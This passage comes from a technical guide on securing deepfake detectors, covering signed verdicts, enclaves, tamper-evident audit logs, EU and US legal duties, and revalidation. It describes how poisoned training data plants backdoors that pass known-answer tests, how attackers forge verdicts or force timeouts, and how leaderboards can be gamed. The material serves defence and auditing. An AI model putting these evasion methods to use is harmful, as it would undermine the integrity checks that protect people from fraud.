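Anyone who controls the connection, the customer's app or the review page could change the server's correct verdict from "fake" to "real". The server's records would still show "fake", so the operator would not notice the change unless someone compared the records with what the customer received.

ETSI requires companies to deliver the result of an identity check securely, for example by signing and encrypting it. For a deepfake detector, the signature should cover the hash of the uploaded file as well as the verdict. If it covers only the word "real", an attacker can copy a signed verdict from one file and attach it to another. Signing the time and the detector's version too would prevent someone from reusing an old verdict on the same file after an update makes the detector stricter.

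ETSI lets applicants' own devices capture the video and check its quality, but when software compares the faces, the company must make the decision on systems it controls. A detector that runs entirely on a user's phone lacks this protection against tampering, because the user may be the attacker.

An attacker may not have to forge a verdict if the customer's software treats a missing one as a pass. Some platforms might publish a video when the detector takes too long to respond, to avoid delaying honest users. An attacker could then get fakes through by overloading the server or exploiting a flaw that can only crash it. It is safer to hold files in a queue until they have a verdict, at least where a missed fake would do serious harm.

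### Secure enclaves and remote attestation

Many companies rent their servers, so they have to trust the hosting company's staff not to interfere with the detector while it runs. A secure enclave, one kind of trusted execution environment, is an area of memory that other programs, and even the machine's administrator, are not supposed to be able to read or change. The NSA guidance recommends enclaves for keeping data unaltered during processing.

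Remote attestation lets a customer check what is running in an enclave before sending it a file. The details vary, but a typical version works like this:

1. As the detector loads, the processor computes a hash of its program. The developer can arrange for this to cover the model, the threshold and the cropping code.
2. The customer sends a random number, which prevents anyone from reusing an old reply.
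3. The processor signs the hash and the random number with a key that only the hardware can use.
4. The customer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, and compares the hash with the one the developer published for the approved version.
5. If both checks succeed, the customer encrypts the file so that only this enclave can open it.

An ordinary signature on a model file shows which model the server should load, while attestation shows which one it loaded. In the threshold example, raising the threshold would change the hash, as long as the hash covers it, and the customer could refuse to send the file. But if the detector fetches the threshold from a database after starting, someone could change it without affecting the hash.

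Attestation also can't rule out flaws in the approved program. The intruder who exploited SGLang on a NEAR AI server could have observed requests there, including ones running in NEAR AI's confidential mode. If the flawed version was the approved one, its hash would have matched. NEAR AI describes what the intruder could read, but an attacker who can run code inside a detector's enclave could probably change the detector's scores too.

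An enclave doesn't prevent tampering before a file arrives or after the verdict leaves. It will process an injected video like any other, and it will run a backdoored model as the attacker intended. The detector also has to sign its verdict inside the enclave, or someone could change the verdict on the way to the customer. A flaw in the hardware could expose the signing key and let an attacker forge the whole reply.

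Enclaves are therefore most useful to customers who trust a detector's developer but not the company that hosts it. They offer much less protection against an outsider who exploits a flaw in the approved software. Operators also still have to install updates and rescore samples.

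## Audit trails for changes and verdicts

An operator needs reliable records to compare live scores with rescored ones, or a running threshold with the approved one. An audit trail is a tamper-evident record of every change to a detector and every verdict it gave. "Tamper-evident" means that people may be able to alter the record, but not without leaving signs.

Unlike an audit trail, an ordinary server log is meant for finding faults, so it may show that a request took 0.4 seconds without showing which model handled it. Administrators can usually edit the log, and many systems overwrite it after a few weeks. The audit trail also differs from the provenance record, which covers where the data and the model came from. It covers what happened afterwards, including who put the model into service and its verdict on each file. The model's hash links the two records.

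### What to record

Each verdict needs its own entry.

| Field | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Hash of the uploaded file | Nobody can prove which file the verdict was about |
| Hash of the model | The operator can't tell whether a bad model gave the verdict |
| Hash of the preprocessing code | A rerun may give a different score for no obvious reason |
| Threshold | A score of 0.6 could have meant either "real" or "fake" |
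| Score | The operator can't apply a corrected threshold later |
| Time | The operator can't match the verdict to a known break-in |
| Operator (the person or program that submitted the file) | The operator of the service can't trace misuse of an account |
| Human override, with the reviewer and reason | A reviewer's decision looks like the detector's |

A hash identifies a model more reliably than a name such as "version 5", because an intruder can replace the model file and keep its name. A reviewer's override should be a new entry that leaves the original verdict in place. Otherwise, a dishonest reviewer could approve a fake and change the record to show that the detector had called it real.

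An entry for a change should give the old and new values or hashes, the reason, the test results, who proposed and approved it, and when it took effect on each server. For a new model, it should also identify the training data and any earlier model it was built from. The NSA guidance advises organisations to track the training data across such a series of models.

An audit trail that covers only releases can miss other important changes, such as changes to permissions. An employee could gain approval rights on Monday, approve a bad model and give up the rights on Tuesday, and the release record would look normal.

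### Making the log tamper-evident

The simplest protection is to chain the entries. The software hashes each entry, then combines that hash with the previous entry's result, so each result also depends on all earlier entries. The table uses the same two-digit arithmetic as the Merkle tree example. Starting from 0, each new result is the last two digits of 31 times the previous result plus 17 times the new entry's hash.

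| Entry | Original hash | Original result | Hash after tampering | Result after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A, fake | 23 | 91 | 23 | 91 |
| Clip B, fake (later altered to "real") | 58 | 07 | 36 | 33 |
| Clip C, real | 41 | 14 | 41 | 20 |

An intruder who controls the log can recalculate every result after the altered entry and produce a consistent chain. The operator therefore has to send the latest result to someone outside the intruder's reach, such as an auditor. If the auditor holds 14 for the third entry, a chain that gives 20 can't be the original. Sending results hourly instead of daily leaves an intruder less time to rewrite recent entries unnoticed. The outside copy also exposes the deletion of any entries it covers. Chaining alone would miss the deletion of the newest entries, because a shortened chain is still valid.

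A customer who wants to check one verdict among millions in a hash chain has to process many other customers' entries. If the operator arranges the log as a Merkle tree, it can give the customer two short proofs instead.

An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry is in the log. To prove that C is in a log of four entries, A to D, the operator supplies the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The customer hashes C, combines the hash with those two values in order, and checks that the result matches the published root. For a log of a million entries, the proof takes about 20 hashes.

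A *consistency proof* shows that nobody removed or altered old entries as the log grew. Suppose the log grows from four entries to eight. The operator supplies the combined hash of the four new entries, and an auditor who kept the old root hashes it together with that combined hash. The result matches the new root only if the first four entries are unchanged.

Neither proof covers a verdict that never entered the log. To guard against this, the operator can give customers a signed receipt with each verdict and its entry number, so they can demand an inclusion proof later. A dishonest operator might also show different logs to different people, but those people can discover this by comparing roots.

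### False entries in an intact log

These methods protect an entry only after the software has written it. Suppose an intruder replaces the detector's cropping code but leaves the settings file alone. If the logging program copies the version number from that file, every new entry will wrongly list the approved version, yet the chain will be intact and every proof will succeed.

Remote attestation can reveal the substituted code, and so can rescoring stored files with the recorded versions.

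Every entry in an audit trail can be accurate even if the model has a backdoor. For example, the log may correctly show that the approved model gave a fake a score of 0.08 and classified it as real. The trail won't reveal the backdoor, but once someone finds it, the operator can use the trail to work out which verdicts it may have affected.

### Tracing a poisoned dataset

In a hypothetical example, a company scores 2,000 photos a day. On 12 June, a vendor warns that someone poisoned dataset C with a trigger that makes detectors classify fakes as real. The company's change records list four recent versions of its detector.

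| Version | In use | Training data | Started from | Affected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 November to 9 January | A, B | Public encoder | No |
| 5 | 10 January to 14 March | A, B, C | Public encoder | Yes |
| 6 | 15 March to 30 April | A, B, D | Version 5 | Possibly, through version 5 |
| 7 | Since 1 May | A, B, D | Public encoder | No |

A search for dataset C finds only version 5. Because a backdoor can survive further training on clean data, as it did in *Where the Devil Hides*, the company also has to search for models built on version 5, which adds version 6.

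Version 7 could still be flawed if the company had used version 5 or 6 to label dataset D, because version 7 would have learned to repeat their mistakes. The labelling records show that people labelled D, so the company keeps version 7 running.

The company will then review the verdicts. Version 5 ran for 64 days and version 6 for 47, so together they scored 222,000 photos. They labeled 11,100 fake and 210,900 real. Because the trigger causes false "real" verdicts, the company will rerun every photo labeled real, plus a sample of those labeled fake in case the poison had side effects. At half a second per photo, the main rerun will take about 29 hours on one machine.

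The company first reruns a few hundred photos through versions 5 and 6 with the recorded preprocessing code. The scores match the log, which suggests that the records are accurate. The company then runs the 210,900 photos through version 7, which classifies 2,400 of them as fake.

Most of these disagreements may be unrelated to the backdoor, because two versions of a detector often disagree about borderline photos. The vendor has described the trigger, so the company's staff search for it and find it in 260 of the 2,400 photos. They also search the other 208,500 photos, since version 7 misses some fakes too, but don't find it there. If they hadn't known the trigger, they could have retrained version 5 without dataset C and looked for verdicts that changed.

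Reviewers had already overridden 20 of the 260 verdicts, which leaves 240 to correct. The company starts with the ones that helped someone open a bank account, and records each correction as a new entry. It also finds from the log that 190 of the 260 photos came from three customer accounts, so it investigates everything else those accounts submitted.

### What missing records would cost

The same investigation would go much worse with gaps in the records.

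| Missing record | Consequence in the example |
|---|---|
| The model that version 6 started from | The company overlooks 94,000 verdicts |
| The model version for each verdict | The company has to rely on release dates, which don't help if servers changed versions at different times |
| Copies of versions 5 and 6 | The company can't check the logged scores or show that the trigger worked |
| The uploaded photos | The company can't rerun any of the affected verdicts |
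| The accounts that submitted the photos | The company doesn't know whom to warn or investigate |

If the company no longer has the photos but still has their hashes, it can ask customers to resend their files and use the hashes to confirm that they are the originals. A bank may have kept its applicants' photos, but a reporter may have deleted a picture that turned out to be unimportant. The company would have to withdraw any "real" verdict it couldn't rerun, even though only about one in 800 of these photos contained the trigger.

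### Privacy and deletion

Keeping every photo in this example would be cheap, since 222,000 photos at two megabytes each would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Consent is a harder problem, because many of the photos show people who never agreed to let a detector company keep their picture. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits how long organisations may keep personal data and, with exceptions, lets people have it deleted. In *Deepfake detection in generative AI*, Romero-Moreno questions whether existing laws adequately balance advances in detection with individual rights.

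Short retention periods can erase the evidence an investigation needs. If the company deleted uploads after 30 days, by 12 June it would have only photos that version 7 had scored. With a 90-day limit, it would still have all the photos version 6 had scored, but almost none of version 5's.

The NSA guidance accepts that owners may need to delete older material. The company can delete a photo and keep its hash in the append-only log, as with a dataset's Merkle tree, as long as the log never held the photo itself.

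A plain hash can still reveal whether the company checked a photo, because anyone with a copy can hash it and look for a match. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the photo before hashing it, storing the number with the photo, and deleting both together. It can also encrypt each photo with a separate key and destroy the key, which makes any backup copies unreadable. The remaining entry may still count as personal data if linked to a customer's account, so the company should keep names in a separate list that it can edit.

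The company can't rerun a verdict on a photo it has deleted, whichever method it uses. One compromise is to delete most uploads quickly but keep those behind serious decisions, such as a frozen account or a criminal charge. Keeping a random 1% of the rest would help less. In the example, that sample would probably include two or three of the 260 photos with the trigger, which might alert the company to the problem but wouldn't identify most of the people affected.

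### Detector output in US courts

A detector's verdict can reach a federal jury through an expert witness, whose methods must be reliable under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. A party might instead offer the verdict through an employee who ran the software but can't explain it. According to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), Rule 702 does not clearly apply in that case. Rule 902(13) lets a party authenticate computer output with a certificate, but the certificate doesn't establish that the output is reliable.

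Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to AI output that a party offers without an expert. The drafting committee, which Furman chairs, decided in May 2026 not to advance it after mixed public comments. Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said courts were already receiving such evidence, especially in criminal cases. In June, the committee's parent body sent the rule back for revision and further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

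The revised draft still suggests what a judge might ask. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain the system. Under its explanatory note, judges would consider what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. They would also consider whether the developer had validated the system in similar circumstances and whether independent evaluators had access to it.

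An audit trail would help answer most of these questions. In the invented example, the model's hash would show that version 5 gave the verdict, so good test results for version 7 would not support it. The defence could also learn that the company had withdrawn version 5.

The draft note is weaker on backdoors. If a system can't be explained, the note lets a party compensate by having an expert describe its training and show, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. But a backdoored detector can have a low error rate in ordinary tests, so a court would also need to know where the training data came from and who could have altered it.

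The committee has a separate draft, Rule 901(c), for evidence that may itself be a deepfake. Anyone who challenges an item would have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI had fabricated it. The party offering the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. Each side might use a detector's score. Judges might also consider scores that they would not let a jury see, because most evidence rules don't bind judges when they decide whether to admit something.

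The committee is holding this rule in reserve because few courts have faced the problem. In a survey reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026), only 15 of 931 judges had dealt with a deepfake challenge. Courts are improvising in the meantime, and Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025) warns of inconsistent outcomes, citing the Puloka case, in which a court excluded an AI-enhanced video. In Canada, Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to release the text in November 2026, according to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026).

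### Duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations that use these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 15 requires the systems to resist tampering, including, where appropriate, through measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data or pretrained components.

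These duties fall short of the audit trail described above. Article 12 specifies minimum log contents in detail only for remote biometric identification, and it doesn't require chained entries or outside copies. Six months may also be too short. If the vendor in the example had discovered the poison on 15 September, a company that kept logs for only six months would have lost every record of version 5's verdicts.

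Whether a detector is high-risk depends on its intended use. The first two rows of the table follow examples in the AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement*, and the others are based on a reading of the Act's list of high-risk uses.

| Use of the detector | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Police checking whether a picture in evidence is a deepfake | Yes |
| Police sorting child abuse material into new images, known images and deepfakes | Not for that use alone, because the software does not judge the reliability of evidence |
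| A court using a detector to help establish facts | Possibly |
| A bank confirming that an applicant is who they claim to be | Probably not |
| A newsroom or platform checking uploads | Generally not |

The same model could therefore be high-risk in one police department but not in another. A department that buys a newsroom detector and uses it to assess evidence could also take on the provider's duties, because Article 25 applies them to anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

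The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, interpret these categories. EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* expected a final version by the end of 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

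None of these logging or poisoning duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. For stand-alone high-risk systems, which would include a police deepfake detector, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Act has transitional terms for systems already in use, so some older detectors may have longer to comply. Until the duties apply, a police force that wants a full audit trail should require one in its contract with the supplier.

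## Periodic revalidation and the risk in every update

An audit trail can show that version 7 of a detector scored a file, but not whether version 7 still works. Revalidation means testing a deployed detector again, on a schedule or after a change, against criteria the owner set in advance. The owner needs one test to check that the running detector is still the approved one, and another to check that the approved one is still good enough.

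### Known-answer tests and fresh fakes

A known-answer test checks that nobody has changed the detector. The owner saves a fixed set of files with the scores and verdicts that the approved detector gave them, later runs the same files through the live service, and compares the results. The scores should match except for tiny rounding differences, even where the original verdict was wrong. For example, if the approved detector missed a deepfake with a score of 0.31, the live service should also score it 0.31.

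Running files with known scores through the detector tests the whole path from upload to verdict, while a hash check covers only the model file. The owner should choose files that would expose particular changes. For example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 changes the verdict on a file that scores 0.6, but not on one that scores 0.98. Photos without faces test the "no face found" rule, and videos in several formats test the decoder. If customers have their own settings, the owner has to run the test for each customer.

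An attacker who controls the server could learn to recognise a small, fixed set of test files and return the saved answers. The owner can make this harder by drawing different files each time from a large secret bank and sending them from ordinary-looking accounts.

To check whether the detector is still good enough, the owner needs recent fakes that the developer neither made nor trained on, along with recent genuine media. A hypothetical company, for example, has 200 known-answer files and collects 430 new fakes for each round.

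| Month | Known-answer scores that match | New fakes caught | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 200 of 200 | 409 (95%) | The approved detector is working well |
| June | 200 of 200 | 301 (70%) | Nobody has changed the detector, but a new generator has become popular |
| August | 57 of 200 | 413 (96%) | An engineer has put a newer model into service without approval |

The company would miss the problem in June if it ran only the known-answer test. Testing only on new fakes would make August's result look good, even though nobody had checked the newer model's training data.

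### How detectors fare on new media

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how badly detectors did on media in circulation. They collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people flagged in 2024 as possibly manipulated, on social media or through TrueMedia.org. For each medium, they tested three open detectors and compared the results with those on the data used in the detectors' original papers.

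| Medium | Average AUC of open detectors on their original test data | Average AUC on the 2024 media | AUC of the best commercial detector on the 2024 media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

The collection probably contains more hard cases than ordinary traffic, because people often submitted items they couldn't judge themselves. The commercial result for audio may be too high, because when the researchers couldn't settle a recording's label from its source, they called it fake only if it sounded fake and at least two commercial detectors agreed. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, similarly found that paid tools did better than free ones on political deepfakes shared since 2018, but that all of them struggled, especially with video.

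In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (2025), Richings, Leblanc and colleagues came closer to measuring how fast detectors decline. They trained a detector on one version of DeepSpeak, a collection of webcam videos, and tested it on the next version, whose fakes came from tools about six months newer. The share of fakes it caught fell from 98.7% to 64.2%. About half of the newer fakes were avatars (videos generated from a single photo), which the older version did not include. The fall may therefore be due as much to this new kind of fake as to improvements in the old kinds.

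The detector's AUC fell much less, from 0.997 to 0.90. It still ranked most of the newer fakes as more suspicious than genuine videos, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms.

Lowering the threshold would not have fixed the detectors' poor performance in a more recent test. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) made 2,420 videos of people speaking in public, using seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. They tested nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++. The detectors had AUCs of 0.76 to 0.94 on Celeb-DF++, a 2025 collection of face swaps and talking faces, but only 0.44 to 0.70 on the new videos. The two sets differ in more than age, because the new generators create the entire scene, whereas the detectors had learned to spot altered faces.

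For speech, the gap between free and commercial detectors is wide. In *VoxENES 2026*, Sharma and Wang (2026) tested eight freely available models on English and Spanish speech from ten recent generators. The best model had an equal error rate of 29%, meaning that at the threshold where it missed fakes and flagged genuine speech at the same rate, that rate was 29%. Four models had equal error rates of 47% or more, compared with 50% for guessing.

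On a leaderboard run by the company Podonos in October 2026, 13 of 28 speech detectors labelled at least 95% of the clips correctly, and all 13 were commercial. Nine of the 11 downloadable systems scored between 48% and 63%. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reports these figures, and its three writers work for the company that makes the top-ranked system. The clips were short, studio-quality recordings in English. Podonos had also made telephone-quality versions but had published no results for them, so a bank can't assume the leaders would do as well on its calls.

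### Whether detectors have a shelf life

Some detectors hold up well on average but do worse on some newer generators. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), a machine detector was right 95.5% of the time in the 2021 study and 94.5% in the 2026 study, but its accuracy was only about 84% on two families of newer speech generators.

A generator's age may matter less than how closely its output resembles familiar fakes. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) measured how far a detector's scores could be trusted as probabilities across 21 generators released between 2016 and 2024. Once the analysis accounted for how well the detector performed on each generator, release date added no significant information. With only 21 generators, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of age.

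BitMind froze its image and video detectors in April 2026 and tested them on fakes made in late June and early July. Miyachi and Uys report that the detectors caught 92% of the images and 80% of the videos, with little change over the three weeks. There is no matching figure for April, so these results don't show how much the detectors had declined. The test also contained no genuine media, so it did not measure false alarms.

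Video detectors show some of the largest losses in these studies, but the studies compare a few points in time and different kinds of fake, so they don't support a rule such as "replace the detector every six months". Owners have to test their own detectors on the media their users submit.

### Government evaluations

Governments are trying to make independent testing more common. The UK Government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* announced a framework, developed with Microsoft and others, to assess all types of detection tool by consistent standards. The framework tests tools on problems such as impersonation, fraud and non-consensual sexual images. The government's February 2026 account says the results will set new standards for industry, but it gives no scores. A related challenge combined benchmark tests with a live event in January 2026, according to CREST's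 *UK Home Office Deepfake Detection Challenge*.

In the United States, NIST has supported recurring public evaluations called OpenMFC. Erokhin and Komendantova explain that these are meant to reduce the bias in developers' evaluations of their own tools. Public evaluations can help a buyer choose a product, but the buyer still has to run its own tests because it may later receive a different version or use a different threshold.

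### How many fakes a test needs

Suppose an owner wants to notice if the true positive rate falls from 95% to 90%. A standard formula gives the number of fakes, n, needed in each of the two rounds being compared:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.95 and p₂ is 0.90. The value z₁ = 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that when nothing has changed, one comparison in 20 will wrongly suggest a difference. The value z₂ = 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means that the test will notice a real fall of this size four times in five. The result is

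n = 2.8² × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430

Smaller falls need far more fakes.

| Fall in the true positive rate | Approximate number of fakes per round |
|---|---|
| 95% to 92.5% | 1,470 |
| 95% to 90% | 430 |
| 95% to 85% | 140 |
| 95% to 80% | 70 |

The formula assumes that the fakes are independent of one another. If one person made all 430 with one tool and ten faces, the test would be much less informative than one with 430 independent fakes. False alarms need a separate calculation. To notice a rise in the false positive rate from 1% to 2%, the owner needs about 2,300 genuine files per round.

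Some published tests are too small for this purpose. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 models on 79 fake and 21 real images chosen for their difficulty. With 79 fakes per round, an owner would notice a fall in the detection rate from 95% to 90% only about one time in five. One extra false alarm among the 21 real images would raise the false positive rate by almost five percentage points.

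A model that labeled every image in that study fake would have been 79% accurate, so the owner should report missed fakes and false alarms separately. The owner should also test at the threshold in use, because some of the models, including BitMind's, ranked images well but classified them poorly at their set threshold.

### Why to split the results

Suppose 21 of the 430 fakes are lip-synced videos, and the detector catches 20 of them. After an update, it misses all 21 but does as well as before on the rest. The overall true positive rate falls from 95% to 90%, which could look like bad luck or mild drift, but the drop from 20 to zero on lip-synced videos is clearly too large to be chance.

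Real differences between generators can be just as large. One detector tested by Shykula and colleagues had an AUC of 0.93 on videos that the generator Wan 2.2 made from text, but only 0.27 on videos from Google's Veo 3.1, so an average of the two would not reflect its performance on either.

Results also vary within a medium. Chandra and colleagues retrained audio detectors on part of their 2024 collection and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was 18 percentage points lower on clips with background music and 7 points lower on non-English speech. A good overall result could therefore mislead a bank with many Spanish-speaking customers.

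The owner should also compare results across groups of people, because a detector may wrongly flag some groups more often or fail to protect them from impersonation. When BitMind tested its image detector on fakes from one face-swapping tool, the AUC was 0.99 for CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity photos, and 0.77 for FairFace, a collection designed to balance racial groups. The photos may also differ in quality and style, so race may not explain the gap, but an owner who saw such a gap should investigate it. Chandra and colleagues found no significant difference by skin colour, but their image detectors were so inaccurate overall that a difference would have been hard to see.

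Splitting results into groups requires more test files. To notice a fall from 95% to 90% in each of ten groups, the owner would need 4,300 fakes. Ten separate comparisons at the 5% level also carry a 40% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. A practical compromise is to use about 70 fakes per group, which is enough to notice a large fall, and to retest any worrying result with new files before acting on it.

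### Keeping test data separate

If test files leak into the training data, a detector can score well on the test by remembering them. To prevent this, the separate team that labels the test set should also collect the files, sign the labels, and keep everything in storage that the training team can't read.

The collectors also have to check for accidental leaks. Before testing some of their video detectors, Miyachi and Uys searched the training data for near-copies of the test clips and removed any they found. File names can also reveal the correct labels, so Deshmukh and colleagues took precautions against that.

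Repeated testing can leak information without exposing any files. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a detector, each of which would catch 95% of fakes in the long run. On a test with 430 fakes, the top score would probably be about 97% by chance. If the developer reports only that score, the detector looks better than it is. Podonos now limits each company to one submission a month, which makes it harder to pick the best of many results.

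Podonos keeps its labels private, but its control over the test still has weaknesses. Selvarajan and colleagues explain that companies run their own detectors on the clips and submit the answers, so Podonos has to trust them about which model they used. Each company also sees its result before deciding whether to publish it. The genuine speech comes from public collections, so a dishonest company could match many clips to the originals. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, but a tester that ran the detectors itself would not have to rely on the companies' honesty.

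Test labels also have to be correct. Listening is an unreliable way to assign them. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, listeners correctly recognised only 64% of genuine recordings in 2026, down from 73% in 2021. Testers can be sure of the labels if they generate the fakes and record the genuine speech themselves, but those files may not resemble what is circulating. Tracing circulating media to their sources takes longer but can work well. When the leader of Chandra's labelling team rechecked a sample, real and fake labels conflicted for at most 2.1% of items in any medium.

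### Would regular retesting catch a compromise?

Attackers compromise a detector to change its verdicts, and tests measure those verdicts, so regular retesting should reveal an attack that does broad damage. If someone raises the threshold or swaps in a bad model, the known-answer results will change, and the detector will probably miss more fakes.

The argument fails for a backdoor, because the detector behaves normally unless the trigger is present. If the approved model already contained the backdoor, all the known-answer scores will match. If the testers made their own fakes, none will carry the attacker's trigger, so adding more won't help.

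Collecting fakes from real traffic improves the odds only slightly. Suppose one fake in 1,000 carries the trigger. A sample of 430 fakes has a 35% chance of including at least one. Even if it does, the owner would see one extra missed fake on top of the 21 or 22 that a detector with a 95% true positive rate normally misses.

The owner has a better chance if it looks at individual misses. It could run the same fakes through an unrelated detector and investigate any that one labels fake and the other labels real, both with high confidence. Most disagreements will have innocent causes, but several that share an odd pattern or come from one account would be suspicious.

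An intruder can also add code that makes the detector pass any file with a particular mark and leaves all other scores unchanged. Neither test would reveal it unless a test file carried that mark. Retesting therefore can't replace checks on training data, signatures on code, or limits on who can change the server.

### The dilemma of updating

A detector becomes outdated if it is not retrained, but each retraining brings in new data, some of which could be poisoned. Every update therefore needs the fresh validation that the NSA guidance calls for.

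Retraining can also weaken a detector when no attacker is involved. Fontana, Diko and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Deepfake Detection*, ran more than 600 simulations in which small detectors were given six datasets in roughly the order of their release. In one set of tests, a detector updated on only the newest batch each time ended with an AUC of 0.59 across the datasets, because it had lost much of what it had learned earlier. Retraining from scratch on all the data gave 0.87. Replaying some old examples and limiting changes to important parameters took less computation and gave 0.85.

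None of the methods made the detectors work on datasets they had not yet been trained on, where the average AUC stayed near 0.5. The datasets ranged from face-swapped videos to general AI-generated pictures, so this test required more generalization than most updates to a face detector would.

Replaying old examples creates a security risk that the simulations did not measure. If a poisoned file enters the stored examples, the developer may train on it again in every later update. The stored examples need the same checks and provenance records as new data.

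The choice of new data can matter as much as the decision to update. Shykula and colleagues took the best detector in their test and replaced its old training data with videos from a single new generator. Training on HunyuanVideo raised the average AUC from 0.76 to 0.82, Wan made little difference, and LTX lowered it to 0.72. Even with HunyuanVideo, the AUC for one type of LTX video fell from 0.87 to 0.67. However, in *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems* (2026), adapting a detector to a new version of a speech generator also improved its results on fakes from the previous version.

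For most owners, refusing all updates is probably worse than accepting the risk of updating. The loss from staleness is large and well documented, and a forger doesn't need a backdoor if the detector already misses a third of new fakes. The owner can still limit how much untrusted data enters each update. If the AUC remains high, lowering the threshold may be enough, and that requires no new training data. If the detector needs retraining, the owner can start with a few vetted sources and hold back contributions from unknown accounts until someone has checked them.

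The developer must also decide whether to build on the previous version or start again from a general pretrained network. Building on the previous version can carry over a hidden backdoor. Richings and colleagues found that this approach gave better results when the developer had videos of only a few dozen people, but starting again worked better with about 100 people or more. Accuracy and security therefore both favour starting again when there is plenty of data, but they conflict in an emergency, when data is scarce. A developer could then release a small patch built on the old version and replace it with a fully retrained model once it has enough new videos.

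### When to retest

| Approach | What starts a test | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | A fixed date, such as the first Monday of each month | Finds slow decline that nobody has reported | A new problem can last until the next test |
| Event-driven | A new version, a library update, a popular new generator or a warning about poisoned data | Tests the detector when the risk is highest | Someone has to notice the event, and an intruder won't announce one |
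| Continuous | An automatic check every hour or day | Finds sudden changes quickly | Correct labels for new media rarely arrive in time to measure missed fakes |

These approaches work best together. Known-answer files need no new labels, so the owner can run that test every hour. Collecting and labelling 430 new fakes takes much more work, so a monthly test may be realistic. The owner should run both tests before and after every update, and again when a new generator becomes popular. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* reports that a detector's competence on a new generator can be estimated without labels. The owner could use such an estimate to decide when to bring the next labelled test forward.

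Owners can test a detector continuously without releasing updates continuously. BitMind's competition refreshes its test material about every four hours, but the three image detectors that Miyachi and Uys compared dated from November, January and April. On one fixed set of recent fakes and matching real images, their AUCs were 0.84, 0.89 and 0.90. The later versions had trained on fakes from the same families of generators as the test fakes, so the gains show the value of adding new data rather than an ability to anticipate new generators. An owner who waits weeks between releases has a less up-to-date detector but more time to inspect the data.

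### Staged release and comparison with the previous version

A new version can pass its tests and still perform badly on live traffic. In a staged release, the owner first runs the new version in "shadow mode", where it scores every upload but the old version's verdicts still apply. The owner then moves a small share of the traffic to the new version, and finally all of it.

The shadow stage is especially useful for deepfake detectors because fakes are usually rare. Suppose a service receives 10,000 uploads a day, of which 100 are fake. If the new version handles 1% of the traffic, it will receive about one fake a day and take 430 days to reach 430. In shadow mode, it processes every upload and will reach that number in less than five days. Reviewers can concentrate on files that the two versions classify differently. Checking those files shows which version is better, but not how many fakes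 both miss.

Comparing a detector's old and new versions file by file reveals more than comparing their averages. Suppose the old version catches 387 of 430 fakes (90%) and the new one catches 409 (95%). The new version catches 34 fakes that the old one missed, but misses 12 that the old one caught. If those 12 come from many generators, the improvement may outweigh them. If 11 come from the same generator, the new version may have lost the ability to recognise that generator's fakes, or someone may have poisoned the training data related to it. The owner should find out which before releasing the update.

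This comparison could also expose a new backdoor if triggered fakes are already in circulation, since the old version would catch fakes that the new one misses. An attacker can avoid this by waiting to circulate them until the new version has fully replaced the old one. To counter this, the owner can keep the old version running in shadow mode for several weeks after the release.

### Rollback

If an update goes wrong, the owner can return to an earlier version, provided they kept its model file, threshold and preprocessing code together, because an old threshold may not suit a new model's scores. To let the server accept the old model without also letting an intruder restore it, the owner can sign a new release that contains the old model, with a new version number and the usual two approvals.

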